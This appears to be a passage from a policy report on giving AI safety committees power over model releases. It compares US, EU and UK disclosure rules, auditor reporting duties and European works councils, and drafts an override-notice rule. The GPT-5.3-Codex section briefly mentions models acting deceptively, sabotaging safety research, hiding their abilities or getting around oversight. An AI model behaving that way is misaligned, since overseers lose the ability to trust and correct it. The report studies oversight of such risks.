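In Europe, only the first supply of a model places it on the market. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, versions that a provider later develops from the same large training run remain the same model, so adding a tool or releasing a fine-tuned version does not count as placing a new model on the market. The provider must still assess the model's risks on a continuing basis. A different company that modifies the model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the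 original training.

### One model, five dates

Suppose Corvane, the fictional developer from earlier, finishes another model. Its engineers start using it in March. Three partner companies get access in April, and ten thousand people try a free preview in May. Corvane sells access through a programming interface in June and publishes the weights in July. Some of the partners and preview users are in the European Union.

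| Step | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: internal use | Not a deployment, but internal-risk duties apply | Not a deployment, but internal-risk duties apply | Usually not on the market |
| April: partner access | Deployment, unless partners are mainly developing or evaluating the model | Same as the FRONTIER Act | On the market if a European partner receives it for commercial use; testing before that may be exempt |
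| May: limited preview | Deployment, unless the main purpose is evaluation | Same as the FRONTIER Act | Probably on the market |
| June: sale through an interface | Deployment | Deployment | On the market |
| July: open weights | Substantial modification, if the change calls for a risk assessment | Probably no new trigger, because the version is the same | No new trigger |

Under the American definitions, Corvane could delay the trigger by two months depending on how it describes its own purposes. If it successfully presents its April and May steps as evaluation, a committee with power over deployments would first have a say in June, after ten thousand outsiders had used the model. Only the FRONTIER Act clearly provides a second trigger in July, when Corvane takes the one step it cannot reverse.

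### An early trigger or a late one

The models behind the Hugging Face intrusion were still experimental, and a thief can steal weights that the company never meant to publish. Both are reasons to start the committee's authority in March. A drafter could copy the broader phrase in the FRONTIER Act, under which a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file.

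But internal use often has no clear starting date. Developers train many intermediate versions, and their staff try them out during ordinary work. A committee that had to approve each version would hold up many harmless steps or start approving them without much thought. It could also delay the tests it needs for its later decisions.

Limited trials with outside users can be useful because some faults probably appear only when many people use a system in ways its engineers did not expect. When a New York Times columnist published an unsettling conversation with Bing in 2023, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab", as Fortune reported. The chance to find such faults is a good reason to start with a small trial, but it does not justify keeping the trial from the reviewers, who could have asked for a smaller group,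 closer monitoring or a way to shut it down quickly.

A June trigger is easy to identify and would produce few unnecessary holds, but it comes too late to prevent harm during internal use, partner access or the preview. A law could use more than one trigger. It could require the committee's approval before anyone outside the company uses the model, except evaluators working under strict limits, and again before the company publishes the weights. Inside the company, the committee's authority could cover a short list of risky activities, such as testing the model's hacking ability or letting it control important company systems. Routine staff use would require only notice to the committee.

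### Who decides doubtful cases

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue criteria for substantial modifications. Developers would then apply the criteria themselves, using a process each large developer describes in its own framework. This is practical because a regulator could not rule on every new feature, but it leaves the first decision with the company that wants to launch. By Murati's account, GPT-4 Turbo went to the safety board only because an executive did not accept what the chief executive had told her.

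Letting the committee define its own authority creates the opposite problem, because the committee could gradually extend its review to every product change. A compromise would require the developer to send the committee a short written notice of any step it considers exempt from review. The committee would have perhaps five working days to object. If it objected, the step would wait until the regulator settled the question, by a fixed deadline. Most notices would take only a few minutes to read, and the company would have a written record of who classified each step and why.

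This procedure works only if the committee hears about the step. Partners who hold a copy of the model would need the same duty to give notice, under the statute or as a condition of access. Otherwise a partner could do what Microsoft did in India, and the committee might again learn about it from users.

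## Advice and published reasons: the UK governance code and California's AI law

Comply or explain differs from advice only in requiring management to publish its reasons for rejecting a recommendation. Britain has governed its listed companies this way for more than thirty years, and its record shows what kind of reasons companies give. California and the European Union have more recently imposed publication duties on AI developers, though these differ from the British rule in important ways.

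### How the British rule works

The UK Corporate Governance Code consists of broad principles and 41 more specific provisions. Under one provision, a chair should not stay on the board for more than nine years. Following the Code is voluntary, but commercial companies listed in the UK must either comply or explain how they have departed from it, according to Mondaq's *Corporate law update* (2026). The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which publishes the Code, reviews a sample of annual reports every year. It leaves shareholders to judge each explanation, and they can vote against the directors or sell their shares.

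Supporters expected this to work better than a strict statute, which they thought would encourage box-ticking. A company could keep an unusual arrangement if it persuaded its investors that its circumstances justified it, but would come under pressure to change if its reasons were poor.

The FRC's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026) advises companies to describe the background, justify the alternative they chose, discuss its risks, and indicate whether and when they will comply. Under that standard, if the fictional developer Corvane overruled its committee, management would have to describe the weakness in its biological safeguards, argue that the danger was tolerable, and give a date for the repairs. It could hardly publish all of this without helping attackers. An AI rule would therefore have to allow some redaction, which could also let management conceal a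 weak reason.

### What companies wrote

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005) checked 1,286 annual reports from 245 large non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004 against eight provisions of the Code. Average compliance with a provision rose from 76.7% to 91.4%, so the Code changed how companies organized their boards.

The explanations were much weaker. In 17% of departures the company gave no reason, although the Code required one. The researchers counted a reason as specific if it contained verifiable facts about the company's circumstances, whether or not it made business sense. For most provisions, only about two in ten departures came with a reason that met even this lenient test. The other explanations were general. Reuters, for instance, had no senior independent director in 1999 because it considered the appointment "to be unnecessary at present".

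Shareholders did not seem to mind. Companies tended to repeat the same explanation every year until they began to comply. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and explained the departures badly or not at all. Its investors apparently left it alone while it was doing well. In July 2004, after taking over a rival, it issued the first profit warning in its history, and more followed. Shareholders pushed for change only after these warnings, and Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005.

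Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also found that share returns at companies with poor or missing explanations were about 5% a year lower than at the rest, before adjusting for risk. They concluded that investors were overlooking useful information. The finding on returns is less secure than the counts because they did not control for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising.

More recent evidence suggests the problem has lasted. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) found that 25 of 100 randomly chosen companies reported a departure, down from 73 in 2022. The number rose to 39 in the latest review, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). This was the first review under a revised Code, so the increase may not mean that companies have become more willing to depart from it.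 Some companies explained the risks of their approach and how they were addressing them, but the FRC still judged the quality of explanations inconsistent. In its March guidance, the FRC also reported that several companies had claimed full compliance despite clear, undisclosed departures.

The FRC (2026) blames a culture in which companies, investors and their advisers distrust departures from the code. Companies therefore declare full compliance even where another arrangement would suit them better. A former investment manager gives a second reason in the Institute of Directors' *From principles to prosperity*: large index funds own shares in thousands of companies and have few people to engage with them.

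Some of that suspicion would be useful to a safety committee. The British record suggests that companies often prefer complying to defending a departure in public, and an AI developer's executives might accept a committee's advice for the same reason. But appointing another independent director costs little compared with missing a launch date. Executives could also press the committee to soften its advice until they had no departure to explain. Shareholders are worse judges here, because they can profit from an early launch while other people suffer the harm.

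### What AI developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model, and what internal governance practices ensure this. The law does not require a safety committee, and a company that has one does not have to disclose that executives overruled it.

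A large developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report summarizes the risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card, the technical document that many developers already release with a model, is enough if it contains the required information. The developer may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

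In effect, each company writes its own code. Unlike a British company, it cannot lawfully depart from that code by giving a reason, but it can change the code. It then has 30 days to publish any material change and a justification for it. A developer could apparently relax a rule on Monday, launch a model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later, as long as its statements on launch day were not misleading.

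Anyone can read these documents, but only California's attorney general can sue over them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group.

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must send a model report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time they place a model on the market. The report must explain why they consider the remaining risks acceptable, what could undermine that judgment and how they decided to proceed. A signatory acting in good faith may send an interim report with these reasons and complete it up to 15 working days later. The public receives at most a summary of the report.

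This is closer to the British model than SB 53 is, with a regulator in place of the shareholders. The AI Office has technical staff, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine one that refuses. But if a report arrives on launch day, the Commission has no time to act before people start using the model.

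New York considered a stronger rule. An early text of its RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction and for fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Under such a ban, a committee's written warning would have been valuable evidence against a company that ignored it.

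Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. The amendments appear to have removed the ban. They also cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began about a month after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking the law (Nolan, 2026: *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

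According to the Midas Project, the framework required special safeguards to prevent any model in that category from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If it had not, it failed to follow its own published framework, which SB 53 forbids.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. In its view, a model needed these safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI said that its tests and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

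The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The critics' complaint about timing is well founded. OpenAI wrote the framework and could have corrected it at any point, yet outsiders learned how the company understood the rule only when the model came out. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI broke the law. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but that exception does not cover the duty to comply with the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and then whether proxy tests were enough to rule out long-range autonomy.

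The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain, whose report Calvin co-signed, still said only that "some have claimed" there was a violation. The state does not appear to have taken any public action on the complaint since then.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed with the company's executives in this case, so the executives did not override anyone. The company also used the group's opinion in its defense. An advisory committee can therefore strengthen a company's legal position, which gives executives a reason to want members who tend to agree with them.

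### Whether the law rewards weaker promises

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called SB 53 a low floor because a company could adopt any safety plan it liked and change it as needed. Three months after the complaint, OpenAI published a new plan, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU code. OpenAI still uses the older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

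Not For Private Gain called the new document a "watered-down version" of the old one and identified four differences.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reach "critical" capabilities | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI works with them to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
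| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient | Makes recommendations that inform OpenAI's reasons for accepting a risk |
| Internal deployment | Covered | Covered in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight |

The new framework also gives the board's Safety and Security Committee a small role. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework, and the committee receives material updates "for oversight". The framework does not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

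If the new framework had applied in February, the Midas Project would have had much less basis for accusing OpenAI of breaking its commitments. The framework commits OpenAI to "appropriate" safeguards and lets the company decide what they are. Precise promises are easier to break than vague ones, so a law that punishes only broken promises gives companies a reason to be vague.

That does not prove that OpenAI wrote the document to escape liability. The EU code also required a public summary, and a company might reasonably want one text for regulators and another that its researchers can revise freely. The new framework is also stricter in places. It covers harmful manipulation and states that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. The Preparedness Framework still seems to influence the company, which paused some of Astra's training when that model approached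 a critical level of cyber capability. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could still break that law by falsely claiming to follow the older framework.

Still, a developer now risks a penalty for breaking the weaker document and, in most cases, only criticism for breaking the stronger one. The early RAISE text partly addressed this by requiring an annual independent audit and safety protocols specific enough for a third party to readily check whether the developer had followed them. A company could still have promised little, but it would have had to state its commitments clearly.

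### The effect on a launch date

Publishing reasons takes very little time, so companies can accept disclosure without changing their release schedules. For the same reason, disclosure does little to help a safety committee when the release date is fixed.

Disclosure helps outsiders find problems. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a safety report. But customers already had the model when the group complained, and any penalty would have come even later. Morrison's shareholders also waited until something had gone wrong. They could still replace the board, but an AI developer cannot undo an attack that its model made possible.

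A law could make published reasons more effective by requiring the company to publish them a week or two before the launch, together with the committee's recommendation in its own words. The company would also have to send them to someone with the power to act on a bad explanation before the model is released. Otherwise, management weighs the certain cost of a missed launch against a possible modest fine months later, and it will usually launch.

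## Telling the regulator: auditors' duty to report when a board does not act

Auditors of American public companies must already make sure that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, learns of a serious warning if the board does not act on it. Congress created this duty in December 1995 as section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. Section 10A is a close model for an override notice because it covers cases where a reviewer has found a serious problem and management carries on regardless.

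### How a warning reaches the SEC

The procedure in the U.S. Code starts when an auditor finds information that the company may have broken a law. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor then tells management and makes sure that the audit committee, a group of independent directors who oversee the audit, also knows.

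If the company fixes the problem, the auditor does not have to take it further. The auditor must go further only if it concludes that the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, that management and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and that this failure will probably justify resigning or departing from the standard audit report. It must then report these conclusions directly to the board.

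The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. The auditor may also resign, but must still send the report by the same deadline.

The auditor is not liable in private lawsuits for its conclusions in such a report. The SEC can fine an auditor that willfully fails to report, along with anyone else who caused the failure. But section 10A does not guarantee that the auditor will keep the client.

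Under an SEC rule, which FindLaw reproduces, the company sends the notice to the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant with a copy or summary of the auditor's report, and may add its own view. The SEC keeps the notice confidential, as it does its investigative records, but the company must still make any public disclosure that other rules require.

### How often auditors have used it

The most detailed public count is in *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The SEC received six reports by mid-December 1999 and another 23 by mid-May 2003. Of the 29 companies involved, eight had faced SEC action and ten were under investigation. The SEC had closed the other eleven cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem, was tiny or was no longer in business.

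Auditors have made few of these reports. The SEC's *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2025* (2025) gives an average of about five a year over 29 years, which implies roughly 145 in total. When Francine McKenna (2012), who writes about the auditing industry, asked for yearly figures from 2007 to 2011, the SEC withheld them as investigative records.

The accounting profession's explanation is that the threat of a report works. Its professional body told GAO that management or the board usually deals with an illegal act once the auditor raises it. The SEC also argues that the duty gives auditors "additional leverage" over management. A speech on the SEC's website describes a lawyer who made a similar threat, telling a company's directors that he would report them the next day unless they dealt with a problem. Five minutes before his deadline, when he was already at an SEC office, they called to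 say they would resign. This is only one anecdote, but counts of reports leave out cases where the threat was enough.

Critics think auditors avoid reporting. Representative John Dingell, who had requested the GAO review, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter published by the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats (2003). *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that detection depended more on employees, journalists and industry regulators than on auditors, investors or the SEC. However, the sample would miss any fraud that an auditor had persuaded a company to correct quietly.

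The SEC's enforcement record gives the critics some support. By May 2003 it had brought seven actions against auditors for allegedly failing to report likely illegal acts, or about one for every four reports it had received. Five of those auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years. Reports became more frequent around the time the SEC filed the first of these actions, in October 2000, although Enron and other accounting scandals could also explain the rise.

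An auditor can also avoid the duty to report by never making the finding that triggers it. In 2011 the SEC sanctioned Indian affiliates of the accounting firm PwC over their audits of Satyam, a company at the center of a large fraud. McKenna noted that the section 10A charge against them was for doing too little to detect illegal acts, not for failing to report acts they had found.

Both explanations are probably partly true, and the strict conditions for reporting would keep the number of reports low in any case. But the evidence that some auditors stayed silent is firmer than the evidence that many threats succeeded. A law for safety committees should therefore require proper testing as well as reporting, or a committee could avoid sending notices by not looking hard for problems.

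### Lawyers and departing directors

Lawyers who represent public companies before the SEC have a weaker duty than auditors. A lawyer who sees evidence of a serious violation must tell the company's chief legal officer, or both that officer and the chief executive. If they do not respond appropriately, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. The lawyer does not have to tell the SEC, but may do so without the company's consent in some circumstances, according to GlobalCapital's *Derivatives, Issuers & Counsel*. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, it was still considering a "noisy withdrawal" provision, under which a lawyer who got no proper response would quit and notify the SEC, but it never adopted one.

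Lee (2022), then an SEC commissioner, pointed out in *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI's Corporate Governance* that in almost twenty years the SEC had not brought a case that found a breach of this rule. The warnings stay inside the company, so the SEC is unlikely to learn that a lawyer failed to give one.

*“Minimum Standards” for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC* (Halper, Hogan and Magid, 2022) defends the SEC's restraint in regulating lawyers. It argues that executives may stop seeking candid legal advice if they fear regulators will examine it. This concern applies less to a safety committee, whose findings are mostly technical. But a company could invite its lawyers to committee meetings and then claim the discussion was privileged. The committee should therefore keep its test results and recommendations in a separate record that contains no legal advice.

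Directors can make a disagreement public by resigning. A listed company must then file a public form, generally within four business days, according to the law firm Weil (2023). If the director resigned over a disagreement about the company's "operations, policies or practices", the form must describe the circumstances, according to SEC staff guidance reprinted by PwC.

Companies almost never report such a disagreement. *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (Eckstein and Granov, 2024) found 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives at S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2024, of which the companies attributed only four to a disagreement. Most people probably did leave for ordinary reasons, but the filings are not reliable evidence of that. When Peter Thiel left Meta's board, the company's filing mentioned no disagreement, though later reports described his frustration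 with its metaverse policy.

Eckstein and Granov suggest that directors stay silent because they fear lawsuits and a reputation as troublemakers, and that companies do so to avoid a fall in their share price. Even the rare open disagreements had often reached the press before the company filed the form.

A resignation filing would be a poor substitute for an override notice. It reaches the public only after the dissenter has lost any influence over the release, and the company writes it. It also covers directors but not the staff who sit on committees such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

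### A draft override notice

A law could adapt section 10A for a safety committee as follows.

| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Management decides to release a model although the committee has advised against it in writing, has asked for safeguards that will not be ready, or has not had enough time or information to finish its review. |
| Deadline | The company notifies the regulator within one business day of the decision and copies the committee. If no copy arrives, the committee's chair has one more business day to send the notice. The release may not happen before the tenth business day after the regulator receives it. |
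| Contents | The model, the type of release and the planned date; the committee's recommendation in its own words, with any dissent; the test results; management's reasons and planned safeguards. |
| Recipient | One named office with technical staff and the legal power to delay a release. |
| Confidentiality | The regulator keeps the notice secret, but publishes a yearly count of notices and of what it did about them. |
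| Protection | Nobody may sue, dismiss or demote a committee member for sending a notice in good faith, and no confidentiality agreement can prevent a member from sending one. |

The biggest difference from section 10A is the trigger, which in that section is a likely illegal act. Releasing a dangerous model may break no law, so here a disagreement triggers the notice. The rule about unfinished reviews prevents management from avoiding a notice by handing over the test results the night before a launch.

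Secrecy matters more here than in auditing because a notice may describe how to get around a safeguard. The yearly count would let outsiders see whether companies use the system, which McKenna could not do because the SEC refused. Committee members also need more protection than auditors, because an audit firm has many clients, while a committee member on the developer's staff may depend on the developer for their entire salary.

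Others could send warnings too. The FRONTIER Act would have outside evaluators make some referrals within 72 hours, and research ethics boards already report certain problems to government agencies.

### Why the notice needs a pause

Without the ten-day wait, a notice could meet every deadline and still reach the regulator too late to be useful. Suppose a law copied section 10A's deadlines but added no wait, and it applied to Corvane, whose committee opposed a launch planned for Tuesday, March 2, 2027. Executives overrule the committee on Wednesday, February 24, and the committee reports to the board on Thursday. The board has until the end of Friday to notify the regulator but does nothing. The committee's chair then has until the end of Monday, March 1, to send the report to the regulator, and does so that evening. The model goes on sale the next morning, before anyone at the regulator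 has had time to study the test results.

Under the draft rule, Corvane would notify the regulator on February 25 and could launch on March 11 at the earliest. This would give the regulator two weeks to read the results and question both sides, and would delay the launch by nine days. To keep its original date, Corvane would have had to send the notice by February 16, and therefore show the committee the results well before February 15. A company that follows its committee's advice would not face this wait.

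A notice sent after release works better in auditing than in AI, because a company can correct false accounts and compensate investors, at least in part. Corvane might still respond to a late notice by cutting off risky uses of a model it sells through an interface, but the notice would not help once the weights were public.

Later notice still gives the regulator evidence for an investigation and may reveal that one developer keeps overruling its committee. A law might also allow later notice in an emergency, such as when a new version repairs a dangerous fault in a model that people are already using. The company would then notify the regulator on the day of the release, and the exception would cover only the repair.

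### Objections to override notices

Override notices would probably be more common than Section 10A reports, of which there have been only about five a year, because a disagreement over safety is a much lower threshold than an unremedied illegal act. But if twenty developers each overruled their committees once a month, the regulator would receive only 240 notices a year. The SEC received about 2,800 filings about changes of auditor in fiscal year 2002, and its staff reviewed them all, according to GAO, though a notice about a frontier model would take far more expertise to assess. A committee that objects to almost everything to protect itself from blame is a more likely problem than an overwhelmed regulator. Requiring the committee to name a specific harm and the evidence for it would discourage this.

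Executives might also press the committee to soften its findings to avoid a notice, as they might under comply or explain. In a survey described by the National Law Review, 25% of internal auditors in North America reported substantial pressure to suppress or significantly change their findings. Protection from dismissal would not entirely prevent this, because executives can still influence promotions and budgets.

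Several measures would make softening harder. The committee could record its first conclusion before discussing it with management, and any two members could have the right to send a notice. The regulator could inspect a sample of releases that the committee had approved, comparing the original test results with the final recommendation. It could also interview members who resign. Similarly, SEC staff read the correspondence that follows when an auditor stops working for a client, looking for cases in which someone should have sent a section 10A report.

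The regulator's weakness is harder to fix. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Earnings Fraud, Auditor Liability Cases Plunge Under Trump* (2025) counted 20 SEC actions over financial reporting and audit failures by early December 2025, compared with a yearly average of 79. New priorities, a staff exodus and a 43-day government shutdown all contributed. An AI regulator weakened in the same way might leave a notice unread for ten days, and the release would then go ahead.

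A law could require the regulator to acknowledge each notice and give a written decision before the pause ends. This would make it clear when the regulator had neglected a notice, but the regulator would still need engineers who can judge whether a safeguard works. If it also has no power to delay a release, it can only use the ten days to ask management to reconsider.

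## Delay and deadlock: Dutch, German and Ontario workplace committees

Delaying a release is useful only if someone can act before the delay ends. In the Netherlands, Germany and Ontario, Canada, committees inside ordinary companies can hold up certain management decisions on their own authority. If the committee and management cannot agree, a court, a panel with a neutral chair or a government inspector settles the dispute. The laws governing these committees each contain a working procedure for resolving deadlock, though none was written for AI releases.

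### The Dutch month of delay

Dutch companies with at least 50 workers must have a works council elected by the staff. The *Works Councils Act*, in an English translation from the country's Social and Economic Council (SER), requires management to ask for the works council's advice before decisions such as closing a large part of the business, making a major investment or introducing important technology. Management must ask while the advice can still make a real difference.

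If management decides against the advice, it must give the council its reasons and wait one month before carrying out the decision. This delay starts automatically, without a council vote. During the month, the council can appeal to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. If the council does not appeal, the company can go ahead when the month ends.

The council wins an appeal only if management, weighing the interests involved, "could not in all fairness" have reached its decision. Houthoff's *Enterprise Chamber case law on the right of prior advice* (2025) explains that the court first examines the procedure in full, including whether management supplied enough information in time and gave proper reasons. If the court finds no serious defect, it asks whether a reasonable company could have made the decision. Management normally has to answer only the objections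 the council raised in its advice.

The Dutch Supreme Court confirmed in 2018 that judges review management's decision itself only lightly, which leaves management free to choose its own policy. But a former president of the Enterprise Chamber, quoted in Van Slooten's *Is de OR de laatste jaren slechter af bij de OK?* (2022), noted that strict requirements to give reasons can reduce this freedom considerably. A safety committee would therefore struggle to prove that executives had misjudged a biological risk, but would have a better chance of proving that they had withheld test results or never answered a specific warning.

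The court can order the company to withdraw the decision, reverse some of its effects or stop carrying it out. It can also issue temporary orders as soon as the council files its appeal. But no order may infringe rights that third parties have already acquired. A developer that had promised customers access to a model might use this rule to resist a delay.

The only council to win a ruling in 2024 had objected to a plan by the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences to phase out research on monkeys. According to Houthoff, the court found that the academy had relied mainly on principle and had not shown that it had explored alternatives or justified its timetable. The academy had to make a new decision with proper reasons, but it could still reach the same result. The council therefore gained time and a better explanation, but could not veto the plan.

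Companies can often repair a late consultation. De Clercq's *Employee participation in 2024* reports that the chemicals company SABIC involved its councils too late in plans to move its headquarters, but won because it later consulted them extensively. The software company Micro Focus paused talks about redundancies to consult its council, and the court accepted that this made up for the delay, according to Ploum's *Informing the works council during the consultation process*. Ploum's *A look back at Dutch co-determination law in 2025* notes that the court still found the company's information inadequate, because Micro Focus had not explained what a decision by its international group would mean for the Dutch organization. An AI developer could repair a late review this way only before releasing the model.

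A fixed date can make the consultation pointless. In a 2017 case about the sale of the software company Uniface, the parties had written down that the takeover would go ahead whatever the council advised. The court made clear it would not tolerate such practices, and Van Slooten believes companies have since become more careful.

### How often Dutch councils go to court

Appeals are rare. Van Slooten cites an estimate of about 17,000 works councils, most of which probably face at least one decision a year that requires their advice.

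| Period | Petitions a year | Rulings a year | Won by the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–2018 (average) | 65 | 13 | 43% of rulings |
| 2019 | 26 | 7 | 1 |
| 2020 | 31 | 6 | 1 |
| 2021 | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 6 | 1 |

Councils withdrew an average of 73% of cases between 1980 and 2018, and 11 of the 18 filed in 2024. They have only a month to file, so they often file as a precaution while talks continue, or to put pressure on management. Van Slooten counts withdrawals as gains for the council. By that count, councils got something in 70% of the 2021 cases. That figure is probably too high, since some councils may have given up.

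The president of the Enterprise Chamber suggested several reasons for the decline, including the 2018 ruling, better procedure by employers and more mediation. Van Slooten warned that three years of figures were too few to establish that the change was lasting, but the 2024 figures make it more likely that it is.

The court took an average of 150 days to decide works council cases in 2024, according to Houthoff, partly because some cases were paused for negotiations. The automatic delay lasts only a month, so a council that wants to stop a decision usually needs a temporary order as well.

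Management can also avoid the procedure by never setting up a council. The newspaper NRC reported that many companies had for decades ignored their duty to set one up. The Dutch government then said it was considering ways to increase the pressure on them, according to an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament.

### When a Dutch company needs consent

Management needs the council's consent for some staff policies, including those on working hours, safety at work, employee monitoring and the handling of whistleblower reports. If the council refuses, management has to ask a local judge for permission. The judge may grant it only if the refusal is unreasonable or if important organizational, economic or social reasons require the decision. A drafter adapting this rule for AI might leave out the economic reasons, because a developer facing a missed launch could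 nearly always cite one.

If management acts without consent or permission, the council can declare the decision invalid and ask a judge to stop the company from carrying it out. But the council must object in writing within a month, or the decision stands.

Management and the council can agree in writing to extend these rights to other decisions, and the same court procedures then apply, according to the SER text. A Dutch developer could therefore give its works council an enforceable say over model releases without a new law. This is a partial exception to the view of Schuett and colleagues that binding decisions by an internal board are nearly impossible to secure. However, companies registered only five agreements on council powers and procedures in 2025, according to SER's *Jaarverslag 2025*. The agreement also has to be explicit. In a case Ploum describes, a council claimed an extra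 right of consent, and the employer's failure to object was not enough to establish it.

### Germany's conciliation boards

German works councils have a right of co-determination over certain subjects, including working hours, technology for monitoring staff and accident prevention. Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act* explains that the employer can act on these subjects only if the council agrees. If the two sides cannot agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation board, whose decision takes the place of an agreement.

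The Works Constitution Act, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English text, sets out the voting procedure. The employer and the council appoint equal numbers of members to the board and agree on an independent chair. If they cannot agree, the labor court appoints one. The board hears both sides and votes, with the chair abstaining. If the vote is tied, the members discuss the matter again and the chair joins a second vote. Neither side can block a decision by staying away, because the chair and the members who attend can decide without it.

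The employer pays for the board. Once the board decides, either side has two weeks to challenge the decision in court on the ground that the board exceeded its powers.

The law requires the board to act "without delay" but sets no deadline, and there seems to be no published average for how long boards take. Much of the delay can come before the board meets. The two sides must first negotiate seriously, but no rule sets how long these talks should last. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation linked to the trade unions, warns that a side with no interest in a settlement can keep asking for more meetings. It advises councils to set the employer a deadline.

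A court challenge can add months. In 2021, labor courts in North Rhine-Westphalia took an average of 4.2 months to complete the type of proceeding that covers works council disputes, according to Justiz NRW's *Dauer der Verfahren* (2026). They finished 29% within a month, but about 6% took more than a year. The figures cover many kinds of dispute, so they are only a rough guide to how long a challenge to a board's decision would last.

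Most disagreements never reach a board. Fulda and Lesch (2023), in *Partizipationsformen und Konfliktmanagement im Betrieb*, surveyed personnel managers in 2022 and found that about one company in eleven had called a board. They also cite a survey from 2000, based on nearly 400 questionnaires, in which companies settled 98% of conflicts internally and took 2% to a board or a court.

Boards are more common where councils make full use of their legal rights. In that group, 16% of personnel managers said a board had recently helped settle conflicts, according to iwd's *Geschäftsführung und Betriebsrat sind sich oft einig* (2023). Nearly 23% reported unresolved disputes. These answers come from the employer's side, and employers fund the institute that ran the survey.

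Low use of conciliation boards is easier to interpret than low use of auditors' reports to the SEC. If an auditor doesn't report, the company can carry on. If nobody calls a board on a co-determined subject, the employer has either reached an agreement with the works council or cannot lawfully go ahead, though the council may have accepted a poor compromise.

### Ontario's two-person stoppage

Ontario's procedure is designed for dangers that cannot wait for a hearing. A joint health and safety committee has members from both the workforce and management, some of whom are "certified members". Under the *Occupational Health and Safety Act* (1990), two certified members, one from each side, can together order the employer to stop dangerous work or stop using a machine. The employer must comply immediately.

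The stop-work order requires "dangerous circumstances", meaning that someone is breaking the act or its regulations, the breach endangers a worker, and any delay in controlling the danger risks serious harm. If a certified member suspects this, they first ask a supervisor to investigate. If the danger seems to continue, the member calls in a certified member from the other side, and the two can stop the work if both find that the danger exists. Afterward, the two members together or a government inspector can lift the order.

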